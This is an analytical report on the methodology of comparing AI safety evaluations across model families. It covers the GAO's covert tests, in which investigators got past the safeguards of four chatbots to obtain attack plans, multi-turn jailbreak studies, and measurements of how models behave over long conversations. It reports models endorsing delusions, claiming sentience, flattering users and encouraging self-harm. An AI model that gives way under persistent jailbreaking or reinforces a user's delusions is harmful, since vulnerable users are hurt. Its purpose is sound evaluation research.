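Artificial Analysis also tests closed and open models under different conditions. It sends requests to closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models on its own machines without safety filters. It aims to imitate what a motivated attacker could do with each model, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters off. The unequal treatment is correct for that purpose, but the resulting gap between closed and open models may not come from training alone.

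Gray Swan's researchers write the test items for its Frontier Hazard Tracker and keep them private so that developers can't train on them. The tracker had published reports on 78 models by early December 2026. Keeping the items private protects the comparison from one serious confound, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the goals are sensible. On the test of safeguards against chemical misuse, the chance of a break within one attempt was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. On the biological version, the chances were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%, respectively.

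Both tests combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks in their headline scores, so the gap between two models depends on the proportion of each, as it did for families C and D. A reader choosing a model for long conversations would need the multi-turn rate separately.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. Hiding the names is a valuable control because participants can't go easy on a developer they admire or concentrate on one with a weak reputation. In the November 2026 contest, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra (roughly one break per 333 user messages) to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (roughly one per 9).

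The three organisations have overlapping interests. Cisco and Gray Swan are partners in the launch of the Safety Index, and Gray Swan sells evaluations to the kind of developers it ranks. According to Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, this service uses an automated attacker adapted to each customer's model and policies. A ranking that used such an attacker would be fair only if the attacker were adapted equally well to every model.

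### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on areas including conflicting instructions, resistance to jailbreaks and false statements. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviors including flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. The companies switched off some of the safeguards that normally surround the models.

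Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. A single score for "GPT" would have hidden this difference. Cisco's study a year later also found a split among OpenAI's models.

Readers can't compare the two companies' results directly, because each company used its own tests, attackers and judges. Comparing models within one company's tests is safer, but those tests may still be biased for or against its own models. Those models will have an advantage if the company has already used a test to improve them, and a disadvantage if it built the test around their known faults. Neither company's results can show which effect was larger. The exercise was most useful as a way for people with a fresh view of each model to look for faults.

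### Covert tests by a government auditor

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested finished products without telling the companies. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public in November 2026, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Investigators asked two products for help with an explosives attack and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Each product's safeguards activated at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got around them and, in under 12 hours per product, obtained plans that GAO judged feasible.

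According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI, so the kind of user persona was the same for all four products. They limited each test by time rather than turns, ending it when the product gave potentially feasible information or after 24 working hours without it. They began with prewritten prompts, some from NIST, which failed on every product, and then improvised according to each product's answers. The improvised prompts succeeded on all four products, so a test that stopped after the prewritten ones would have found no successes.

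Whether a test scores single replies or whole conversations makes an even bigger difference. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies from the test and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO looked at the whole exchange with ChatGPT and counted it as a success for the attacker. The two also applied different criteria, since OpenAI checked replies against its own rules and GAO asked whether a person could probably carry out the plan. Even so, nearly all the replies in a session can be acceptable while the session still gives the attacker what they wanted.

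GAO's tests can't be used to rank the four products, and GAO didn't publish which product gave which result. GAO tested each product on only one scenario, so any difference between, say, Claude and Gemini might come from the scenario. Assigning the scenarios at random prevents favouritism, but with only two products per scenario it can't separate the effect of the product from that of the topic. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators also started with free accounts and later paid for three of the four products to get higher usage limits.

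GAO also ran only one test per product. One success in one session is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to comparing the models, and that all four companies said their products had improved since the tests. The objection is reasonable if someone uses the results as a ranking. It does little to weaken GAO's main finding, that investigators could get past each product's safeguards, because one success per product is enough to establish that.

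Congress may act on the finding anyway. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold hearings on AI risks when the new Congress begins in January, according to Mascaro (2026), *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Legislators would need a different test to find out which company's product is safest.

### What official guidance asks for

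Official guidance leaves some of these choices open. According to Conley and Chang, NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks and its companion document on generative AI both recommend adversarial testing as part of measuring risk, but neither specifies whether an attack should take one turn or many. They also don't call for success rates by strategy or for a label showing how much data supports each figure. Conley and Chang find the same gaps in NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity and in the robustness rules of the European Union's AI Act.

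Two developers could therefore both follow NIST's guidance, one with single messages and the other with 40-turn sessions, and publish rates that aren't comparable. Cisco has an interest in pointing this out, since it is proposing its own reporting standard. It also makes sense for general guidance not to impose one session length, because a test suited to a hospital's chatbot would be a poor test of a coding agent. Requiring testers to report whatever length they choose would avoid that problem.

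The table below shows how each comparison handled the six conditions. "Fixed" means the condition was the same for every model, and "varied" means it could differ between models or sessions. A dash means this report did not classify the condition, though the paper may have reported it.

| Comparison | Turn limit | Persona | History | Attacker | Settings | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco study, multi-turn part | Unreported | Varied with the strategy | Varied, as the attacker adapted | Unreported | Reasoning varied for Grok; otherwise unreported | Unreported |
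| Safety Index | — | — | — | — | Varied: developers' services for closed models, no filters for open ones | — |
| Hazard Tracker's public contests | — | — | Varied with the participant | Varied: members of the public | — | — |
| OpenAI and Anthropic exercise | Varied with the test | Varied with the test | Varied with the test | Varied with the company | Some outside safeguards off | Varied with the company |
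| GAO's covert tests | Varied; time limit fixed at 24 working hours | Fixed in kind: ordinary people with little AI knowledge | Varied, as investigators improvised | GAO investigators | Varied: free accounts, then paid ones for three products | GAO, with outside experts |

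## How does conversation length affect results, and how can it be controlled?

Attack success tends to rise with the number of turns, as the MultiBreak benchmark found. This could be because models weaken as a conversation goes on, or because a longer session gives the target more chances to fail. "Longer" can also mean more turns, more text or more tries at the same goal, and testers who match two model families on one of these may leave them far apart on another.

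### Turns, tokens and attempts

Most testers measure conversation length in *turns*, or exchanges between the user and the model. Length can also be measured in *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, which shows how much text is in the history. Suppose each user message is 50 tokens long, family G replies in 150 tokens and family H in 800. After 40 turns, G's history holds 8,000 tokens and H's holds 34,000. If the testers stopped every session at 8,000 tokens, H would get only nine turns, and the attacker would have far fewer chances against it.

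The amount of text can matter even when the number of turns doesn't change. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the input of AI agents with between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of other material. The same amount of padding made some models refuse more harmful tasks and others fewer. Even models built to read one or two million tokens also lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks. So when an agent fails to complete a harmful task late in a long session, the cause may be reduced ability rather than refusal.

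An *attempt* is one of several separate tries at the same goal. More attempts raise the measured success rate, as in the earlier best-of-392 comparison. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the increase came between small and moderate numbers of replies. More attempts also add turns. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) allows up to ten attack plans per prompt and ten turns per plan, so one prompt can take 100 turns even though no conversation is longer than ten. Reporting only the ten-turn limit would badly understate the pressure on the model.

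### More chances, or a weaker model?

Let $T$ be the turn on which the target first fails. The *risk per turn* is the chance of failing at turn $t$ for a session that has been clean until then:

$$h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t)$$

Statisticians call this the hazard. *Cumulative failure* is the chance of at least one failure by turn $t$:

$$F(t) = 1 - \prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr)$$

If a target has a constant 2% risk of failing on each turn, 18% of sessions fail by turn 10 and 55% by turn 40, even though the target is just as strong at turn 40 as at the start. If the risk instead rose to 5% after turn 10, 82% of sessions would fail by turn 40. The attack success rate rises with conversation length in both cases, but testers can distinguish them by measuring the risk per turn.

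To estimate the two quantities, testers count how many sessions are still clean before each turn and how many fail on it. Say they start with 100 sessions, and a technical fault cuts off 21 clean ones after turn 2:

| Turn | Clean sessions still running | First failures | Risk at this turn | Cumulative failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 10% | 27% |

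This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times. It counts the 21 lost sessions for as long as they lasted, whereas dividing 25 failures by 100 sessions would treat the lost sessions as safe. Sessions that end without a failure are called *censored*. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies the method to dialogues of up to ten turns and defines failure as the first turn on which the safety score drops below a threshold. The method assumes that the lost sessions were neither safer nor riskier than the ones that continued. This is probably true when sessions are lost to a technical fault, but not when the attacking model gives up whenever the target refuses firmly, because the target was handling those sessions best.

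Both quantities are worth plotting, one above the other, with turns on the horizontal axis and a line for each family. The number of sessions still running without a failure should appear under the lower plot. That number may be small by turn 30, and a single failure will then make the estimated risk jump, so it often helps to pool late turns into blocks of five or ten.

The risk per turn is a poor basis for ranking families, though. Here are two invented families facing the same goals, of which 20% are easy for an attacker and 80% are hard:

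| | Family J | Family K |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per turn on easy goals | 30% | 10% |
| Risk per turn on hard goals | 1% | 1% |
| Overall risk at turn 1 | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Overall risk at turn 10 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Cumulative failure by turn 10 | 27% | 21% |

At turn 10, K looks riskier than J, although no goal is easier to obtain from K. J has already failed on nearly all its easy goals, so its surviving sessions are almost entirely about hard ones. This also makes J's risk per turn fall steeply, even though the model doesn't become more resistant. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, describe the same problem in drug trials, where the frailest patients die first, and faster in one group than in the other. They recommend comparing survival curves, which don't depend on which patients are still alive. For model families, that means ranking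 on cumulative failure at stated turns and using the risk per turn to understand the shape of the curve.

The risk of failure late in a conversation is hard to interpret. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) put 700 questions to nine models, then pushed back with up to eight follow-up messages and recorded when each model first abandoned a correct answer. An abrupt change between one user message and the next was associated with a much higher risk, but a large total amount of change over the conversation was associated with a lower one. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt. That may be right, but one would also expect this result if the conversations that survive several abrupt changes were less likely to fail from the start.

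The risk doesn't have to rise as a conversation gets longer. In the *ADVERSA* experiment, 4 of 15 conversations ended in a successful attack, three in the first round and one in the second. The opening message seems to have mattered more than persistence, though four successes are weak evidence.

### Fifty-one replies in a row

Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran the longest controlled sessions so far, reported in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open models (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B) on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. Another model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and an automated classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each of the tested model's replies safe or unsafe.

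Their "depth" counts individual messages after the opening prompt, not turns. Depth 11 is the target's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first, so reading depth 101 as "101 turns" makes the conversation seem about twice as long as it is when compared with another test's 100 turns.

In the short experiment, the target wrote two alternative replies at each step and the simulated user wrote two alternative follow-ups to each. This produced a tree of 2,048 conversations by depth 11, and the researchers grew ten trees for each model and request. Trees double in size with every message, so for the long experiment they followed single conversations to depth 101 instead, 2,500 for each model and request. The shares of replies labelled safe were:

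| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, the safe share falls from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% after another 45 replies. Most of the drop happens early, with 39 to 57 points lost by the sixth reply and only 16 to 23 after it.

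Salmani and Lewis kept scoring after the first unsafe reply, so each percentage covers every session at that depth, including those that had already failed. The figures therefore measure neither the risk per turn nor cumulative failure. If 44% of the fifty-first replies were safe, at least 56% of sessions had failed by then. The true share is probably higher, because some sessions may have failed earlier but given a safe fifty-first reply.

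The share of safe replies can fall even if sessions that are still clean don't become riskier. If a target had a constant 2% risk of giving way on each reply and never recovered, its safe share would be only 45% by the fortieth reply. But a constant risk can't explain the early drop. In the four rows that start at 100%, the safe share falls to 43–61% over the next five replies, which requires an average risk of at least 9% to 16% per reply. Each row's first-reply figure rests on just 20 replies, but all 80 were safe, so a first-reply risk as high as 9% is very unlikely. The risk therefore jumped once the user began to persist. There is no clear sign of a further rise after the sixth reply. If targets never recovered, the later falls would require an average risk of only about 1% to 2% per reply.

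The researchers acknowledge that persistence isn't the same as length. The number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the target's own earlier replies all grew together. According to the classifier, the simulated user's messages became less harmful while the target's replies kept getting worse, which suggests that the conversation history plays a part. Some of the decline could also come from the classifier, if an increasingly hostile conversation makes it more likely to label a reply unsafe.

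Salmani and Lewis don't try to rank the three models, and their results couldn't support a ranking, because each model also played its own attacker. Both sides of the conversation therefore differ between Llama and Gemma, and Gemma's lower figures might mean that it gives way more easily or that it is a more persuasive attacker. The study also used only two requests, and a different pair might change the order of the models. It does show that a model's first reply is a poor predictor of its sixth.

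### Assigning the length in advance

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues sent the same disguised requests in one message and over several turns. Average success rates were similar, at 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several turns, but some models complied mainly in one format.

A larger experiment fixed each conversation's length before any target model replied. In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 harmful requests, each with an image, and had other models write dialogues of 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns around each one. They then tested 17 models on the single-message version and all four dialogues. The table gives the average success rate across the 17 models, along with the rates for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model InternVL3-8B.

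| | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 19.0% | 33.2% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.3% | 25.5% | 47.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

Each dialogue counts once however long it is, so the rise can't come from extra chances to fail. The rise is steepest at the start, as in the open-model experiment, but five models did better at six turns than at four, by at most 2.6 points.

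InternVL3 came out safer than Gemini in two-turn dialogues, but Gemini came out safer in four-turn dialogues, and by a wider margin. If a test had used only one of these lengths, its ranking of the two models would have depended on which length it used.

Even with assigned lengths, the SafeMT figures don't isolate the effect of length. The researchers used attack techniques such as role-play when writing the dialogues, so going from one turn to two also adds a technique. They wrote the 8-turn dialogues separately rather than extending the 2-turn ones. Other models wrote the earlier replies, and the researchers edited out refusals, so the histories are more compliant than some target models would have produced.

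Zhu and colleagues also combine each model's results into a Safety Index, with weights that shrink exponentially as conversations get longer. Single messages get well over half the weight, and 8-turn dialogues get about 1% or less. They chose this weighting because a model that fails early is easier to misuse. That is reasonable, but it means their index of conversational safety mostly reflects single messages. The separate rates for each length are more useful for judging safety in long conversations.

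Ordinary conversations show a milder effect. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often chatbots flatter users, pose as human or otherwise encourage unhealthy attachment. Of its 969 opening messages, 322 come unchanged from real conversations with ChatGPT, and language models adapted the other 647 from such conversations. Grok-4.7, the best model, broke at least one rule on 32% of opening messages and in 39% of conversations of two to five turns. All 15 models with results for both sets broke rules in a higher share of conversations than opening messages, which the researchers attribute partly to each conversation containing several replies. The conversation set also differs in content, since it uses only real users' messages and includes only conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one wasn't.

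Model rankings on opening messages and in longer conversations are related but differ considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in longer conversations, mainly because they imitated human speech and flattered users much more often in those conversations.

In a separate experiment, a simulated user continued 270 conversations for three more turns with three older models. The share of replies breaking a rule rose from 25.6% at turn 2 to 31.5% at turn 4 when the opening reply had followed that rule, but stayed near 68% when the opening reply had already broken it.

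Violations also clustered in the same conversations. If turns were independent, a 25.6% violation rate on each of three turns would produce at least one violation in 59% of the initially clean cases. The actual figure was 45.9%, even though the rate rose.

### When the target decides how long a session lasts

Many campaigns stop a session at the first successful attack, as Talokar and colleagues openly do. This saves time and money, but it makes session length a result of the test, since weaker targets fail sooner and so have shorter sessions.

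Suppose family L has a 2% risk of failure per turn and family M 10%, with a limit of ten turns. By the limit, 18% of L's sessions and 65% of M's have failed. L's sessions last 9.1 turns on average and M's 6.5. Correcting for this difference by comparing sessions of equal length would hide most of the 47-point gap in failure rates. Every session that ended before turn 10 ended because the attacker succeeded, so both families have a 100% failure rate at lengths one to nine. Among sessions that reached turn 10, L fails in 2% and M in 10%, a gap of eight points. Adding observed length to a regression has the same flaw, though it is harder to see.

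Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the general problem with an example. A school randomly assigns some pupils to a civics class, and researchers want to know whether it makes them more likely to vote. The researchers then compare only pupils with low political interest after the class. Those who took the class and still aren't interested are unusually apathetic, whereas the uninterested pupils who didn't take it include many whom it would have inspired. The two groups are no longer alike, so the class could appear to reduce voting. The bias can be any size and go in either direction, and collecting more data doesn't remove it. Of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals, 35 had adjusted for or selected on something that the treatment could have changed.

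In a red-team comparison, the model family is the treatment, so the analysis should not adjust for anything the target model influences during the session, including the observed number of turns, the number of refusals and whether the attacker gave up. Dropping sessions can bias the comparison in the same way. Li, Krishnan and Padman keep only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. This makes sense for studying whether pressure makes a model change its answer, but it means each model is tested on its own set of questions. A model that initially gets more of the hard questions right is then tested on them, and may look easier to sway as a result.

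None of this applies when testers assign lengths beforehand. In the earlier example, the whole gap between families A and B came from the mix of 5-turn and 40-turn sessions. The families could be compared at equal lengths because the schedule set those lengths and the models had no influence on them.

### What to fix before the first session

The simplest control is a common turn limit. If every family gets up to 40 turns for each goal, one set of sessions gives cumulative failure at turns 5, 10, 20 and 40, and stopping at the first success does no harm to those figures. Testers can also report the average number of turns up to and including the first failure, counting a session that stays clean as lasting the full limit of $L$ turns,

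$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \bigl(1 - F(t)\bigr), \qquad F(0) = 0$$

which separates families that reach the same final failure rate at different speeds. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this measure with a limit of 20 steps, and Talokar and colleagues use a close relative that counts attack plans instead of turns. Either number is meaningful only alongside its limit.

Testers need to assign session lengths even if they set a turn limit, because an attacker who has 40 turns will pace the attack differently from one who has five, and may spend the first five on small talk. To measure how well model families resist short attacks, testers need sessions planned to be short. They should assign lengths at random, with the same spread for every family and goal. Both the open-model study and SafeMT found the steepest changes early, so lengths that double, such as 1, 2, 4, 8,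 16 and 32 turns, use a limited budget better than evenly spaced ones.

Testers should write down the stopping rule before testing starts. Besides success and the turn limit, it should cover what happens when the attacker refuses to continue, a filter cuts off a reply, or a company suspends the account. If testers stop sessions early because they seem hopeless, the score will partly reflect the testers' patience, and they may well give up sooner on a model family with a reputation for resisting attacks.

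If the budget allows, it is better to continue each session and keep scoring after the first failure. Every session then runs to its assigned length, so length can't depend on the target. Testers can still record the turn of the first failure, and they also learn whether the target recovers. For L and M above, running all sessions to ten turns would take about 9% more turns for L and 54% more for M. What the attacker does after succeeding must follow the same rule for every family. For example, the attacker could repeat the request, as the simulated user did in the 51-reply sessions. Results from after the first failure belong in a separate column, to distinguish models that comply once and then recover from those that keep complying.

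Testers should report token counts alongside turn counts for every family, for example as the median size of the history at turns 5, 10, 20 and 40. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so testers should count all the histories with one tokeniser, or count words. They shouldn't correct the failure rates for these counts, since much of the difference comes from the target model's own wordiness. Cutting every reply to the same length would equalise the histories but test the models in an unnatural state. If the size of the history seems to explain a gap between families, a better check is a small extra experiment that adds the same amounts of neutral text to every family's sessions while keeping the number of turns fixed.

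## Should every model face the same conversation history or build its own?

Even with equal numbers of turns, two targets can end up in very different conversations. Testers can remove this difference by showing every target the same history, or keep it on the grounds that the targets helped create it. The two approaches measure different things and can produce different rankings.

### Three ways to hold the conversation

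In a *replayed history*, testers give every target the same earlier conversation, word for word, and the target answers the latest message. This is easy because the calling program can label another model's replies as the target's own. In a *scripted session*, testers fix only the user's messages, and each target's own replies stay in the history. In a *live session*, the target's replies also stay in the history, but the attacker adapts each message to what the target has just said.

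| | Replayed history | Scripted session | Live session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every target | Everything before the scored reply | The user's messages | The goal and the attacker's instructions |
| What it measures | The response to a given situation | The response to a given series of messages, including the effect of the target's own replies | How often this attacker succeeds against this target |
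| Model calls for 1,000 sessions of 20 turns, without the judge | 1,000 | 20,000 | About 40,000 with an AI attacker |
| Main weakness | The target might never have got into that situation | Later messages may not fit the target's replies | Histories can differ for reasons unrelated to the target |

Replay gives the tightest control. If two targets answer the same message after the same history and one fails more often, the earlier conversation can't be the reason. Replay also makes the risk per turn comparable between families, since both can start from the same set of clean histories. But the target has to continue from replies that another model wrote. In SafeMT, for example, a target that would have refused at turn 1 might have to answer at turn 8, after seven replies that went along with the user. Its failure rate in that case measures how well it recovers from mistakes it might never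 have made.

Scripted sessions avoid that problem, but a scripted message may not make sense after the target's previous reply. For example, the third message might ask the target to expand on its second point when the target has just refused to make any points. That mismatch makes it easy for the target to refuse again, whereas a live attacker would have tried something else. Scripts work best when no message depends on the previous reply, as in a list of separate questions.

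Live sessions come closest to a real attack, but the other party to the conversation can affect the score. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Part of GPT-5's higher figure may come from having had a more persuasive opponent, rather than from giving way more easily. The researchers always paired models from different families, so GPT-5 sometimes debated Claude, while Claude never debated itself. They also report that Claude often refused the safety questions, which helped it persuade its opponent that a request was harmful.

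A target's own earlier replies probably matter too. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) ran scripted sessions in which three open models answered a series of harmful requests. On one set of requests, the models refused 90% of the time if they had refused the previous request, but only 33% if they had complied. These rates alone don't prove that the earlier replies were responsible, because the researchers had placed similar requests next to each other, and a model that refuses one request about weapons will tend to refuse the next one anyway. Shuffling the topics weakened the pattern, but that would happen under either explanation. A direct test has to keep the request the same and change only the earlier replies.

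A ranking of how easily attackers can break each model family should be based mainly on results from live sessions. Keeping a conversation from going wrong is part of being safe, and replaying a fixed history doesn't measure that ability. Replay is more useful for finding out why two families differ.

### Swapping histories between targets

Testers can connect the two approaches with a *swap design*, in which each target continues from its own history and from the other's. They first run live sessions with both targets on the same goals and save each conversation at a turn chosen in advance. They then give every saved history to both targets and score what follows. Here are some invented failure rates:

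| | On A's histories | On B's histories |
|---|---|---|
| A answers | 10% | 22% |
| B answers | 14% | 30% |

When each target continues from its own histories, as in a live session, A fails 10% of the time and B 30%, a gap of 20 points. To split the gap, one can first change the target and then the history, or the other way round:

$$20 = \underbrace{(14-10)}_{\text{target: } 4} + \underbrace{(30-14)}_{\text{history: } 16}$$

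$$20 = \underbrace{(22-10)}_{\text{history: } 12} + \underbrace{(30-22)}_{\text{target: } 8}$$

The targets' responses to a common history account for 4 or 8 points, depending on the order of subtraction. The two answers differ because B's histories worsen B's results by 16 points but A's by only 12. Neither order is more correct, so testers should publish all four rates. If they need a single split, they can average the two answers, which gives 6 points for the target and 14 for the history.

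The history's share may come from the model's own behaviour or from the way the test was run. If B's histories are worse because B made concessions early on, its developer should work on its early replies. If they are worse because B happened to face better attackers, the testers are responsible. The four rates can't distinguish these cases, so the attackers still have to be comparable in the original live sessions.

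When swapping histories between targets, testers should keep every saved history, including those in which the target had already failed. Dropping the failed ones would leave each target with a different set of goals. Testers should also generate new replies for all four cells, even where a target continues from its own history and already has a live score, so that they don't compare live results with replayed ones.

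The design also needs a lot of data. With 200 histories in each cell, the 4-point difference between the two splits would have a margin of error of about 11 points if all the results were independent. Five families would need 25 combinations of target and history source. A version that needs less data pools an equal number of histories from each family and gives the whole pool to every target.

### A test bank built from one family's failures

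*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the largest test based on real conversations with people who reported harm, shows why the origin of a history matters. The 18 people reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, linked to their use of chatbots. The researchers took 589 different histories of up to 20 messages from their transcripts. At each user message, they gave the target model the exact transcript up to that point and scored its reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. They never added its reply to the conversation, so every target faced the same messages throughout.

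The researchers tested 16 models from five families. The share of replies with delusional content ranged from 11.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 70.0% for Grok 4.20. Newer and larger models weren't consistently better. For example, 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had delusional content, compared with 56.0% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

All 16 models produced less delusional content than the original transcripts, where the share was 86.2%. This doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots have improved. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, was one of the 16, and its share was only 50.3% when it was rerun on the same histories.

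Selection is probably a large part of the reason. For each behaviour, Moore and colleagues chose stretches of conversation in which it was especially frequent, and reviewers kept those that showed it clearly. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so a collection of its worst replies will include some that occurred by chance and don't recur in a rerun. The original chats may also have had system prompts, memories of other conversations or a different version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote only 64% of the original replies in the selected histories, and unidentified models wrote another 26%. The results don't show how much each factor contributed.

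Selection can also distort comparisons between families, even if testers ignore the original scores. Imagine 1,000 conversations, half about spiritual revelations and half about secret inventions. Family P fails in 50% of the spiritual ones and 10% of the others. Family Q does the reverse, so both fail in 30% overall. The testers run all 1,000 with P and build a test bank from the 300 in which it fails:

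| | Spiritual | Inventions | Whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the bank | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| P fails when rerun | 125 | 5 | 130 (43%) |
| Q fails | 25 | 25 | 50 (17%) |

P's failure rate drops from 100% to 43% even though the model hasn't changed. Q looks more than twice as safe as P, although they are equally safe, because the bank contains few of the conversations that Q handles badly. If the testers add the 300 conversations in which Q fails, both families have a failure rate of 30%. A bank collected from GPT-4o could be unfair to GPT-4o in the same way, and perhaps to other models with similar weaknesses.

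Testers should ideally select histories by what the user says, without looking at the replies. For example, they could take a random sample of conversations in which a user mentions stopping medication. If they can get enough material only by choosing conversations in which a model failed, they should apply the same rule to every family, take equal numbers from each and report the results separately by the family that produced the history.

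### What 350 more messages did

DelusionEval also tested whether more history makes replies worse, but only with GPT-5.4. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies. The rate rose to 41.1% with 350 more messages from the original conversation placed before the history.

Those messages contained many bad replies by the original chatbot, which GPT-5.4 might simply have imitated. To check this, Moore and colleagues fitted the regression

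$$y = \alpha + \beta_d \frac{N}{100} + \beta_p \frac{p}{0.1} + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, $N$ is the number of added messages, and $p$ is the share of earlier chatbot replies that already showed it. The coefficient $\beta_d$ then estimates the effect of 100 more messages when that share stays the same. It came to about +6 percentage points for romantic and other relationship-building behaviour, +4 for delusional content and −4 for discouraging harm. There was no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harm.

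So imitation of the same behaviour doesn't explain everything. The regression still can't isolate the effect of length, because the added messages were real messages from the same troubled conversations, and their content could matter in ways that $p$ doesn't capture. The mix of conversations also changes with length, since only long ones have 350 earlier messages to add, and people who write that much may differ from the rest. The researchers avoided this second problem in extra analyses of delusional content and discouraging violence by using the same set of conversations at every length.

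The test doesn't show whether Claude, Gemini or Grok would have changed by the same amount, which is the more serious gap for comparing families. Cost may be one reason for the gap. A standard run cost $34 to $228 per model, including the judge, and the 28 runs of GPT-5.4 at its default setting cost $1,854.

### One history, five models

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared model families at several conversation lengths and found that the same history made some models worse and others better. One of the researchers created that history in September 2025 by playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. Lee gradually became convinced that reality was a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself Anima, claiming that it was becoming conscious and helping Lee log evidence for the simulation. The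 researchers left the transcript unedited.

Five models then received worrying messages from Lee, for example about stopping his medication or withdrawing from his family. Each message came with no history, the first 50 turns or all 116 turns (about 30,000 tokens). These "turns" appear to be single messages, so the full history would be 58 exchanges. Human raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and on protective behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

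| Model | Risk: none → 50 → 116 | Safety: none → 50 → 116 | Significant effect of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 → 1.50 → 2.12 | 0.71 → 0.31 → 0.15 | Riskier and less protective |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.90 → — → 2.08 | Average 0.64 | Riskier |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.65 → — → — (average 1.91) | Average 0.33 | None, though the rise in risk came close |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Average 0.26 | 1.96 → 2.79 → 2.47 | More protective |
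| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.33 → 0.04 → — (average 0.12) | 1.71 → 2.71 → — (average 2.35) | Less risky and more protective |

A dash marks a score that Nicholls and colleagues don't state in their text. The scores for the full history seem to include three extra messages that made sense only with that history, so comparing none with 50 is cleaner. The significance tests used only the 12 messages that appeared at all three levels.

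The gap between OpenAI's two models grew most clearly. GPT-4o's risk score was 0.44 points above GPT-5.2's with no history and 1.46 points above it after 50 turns. GPT-4o continued the shared world of the earlier conversation, while GPT-5.2 used that conversation as evidence that Lee was unwell. A single-message test would have badly underestimated the difference between the models.

The results support dividing the models into two groups, with GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok in the riskier one, but not ranking them within either group. They come from a single fictional history and, with a few exceptions, one reply per message. In a spot check, five extra replies from Claude to one message all took the same approach. Of five extra replies from Grok to a different message, about Lee ending his life, four encouraged him and one hedged.

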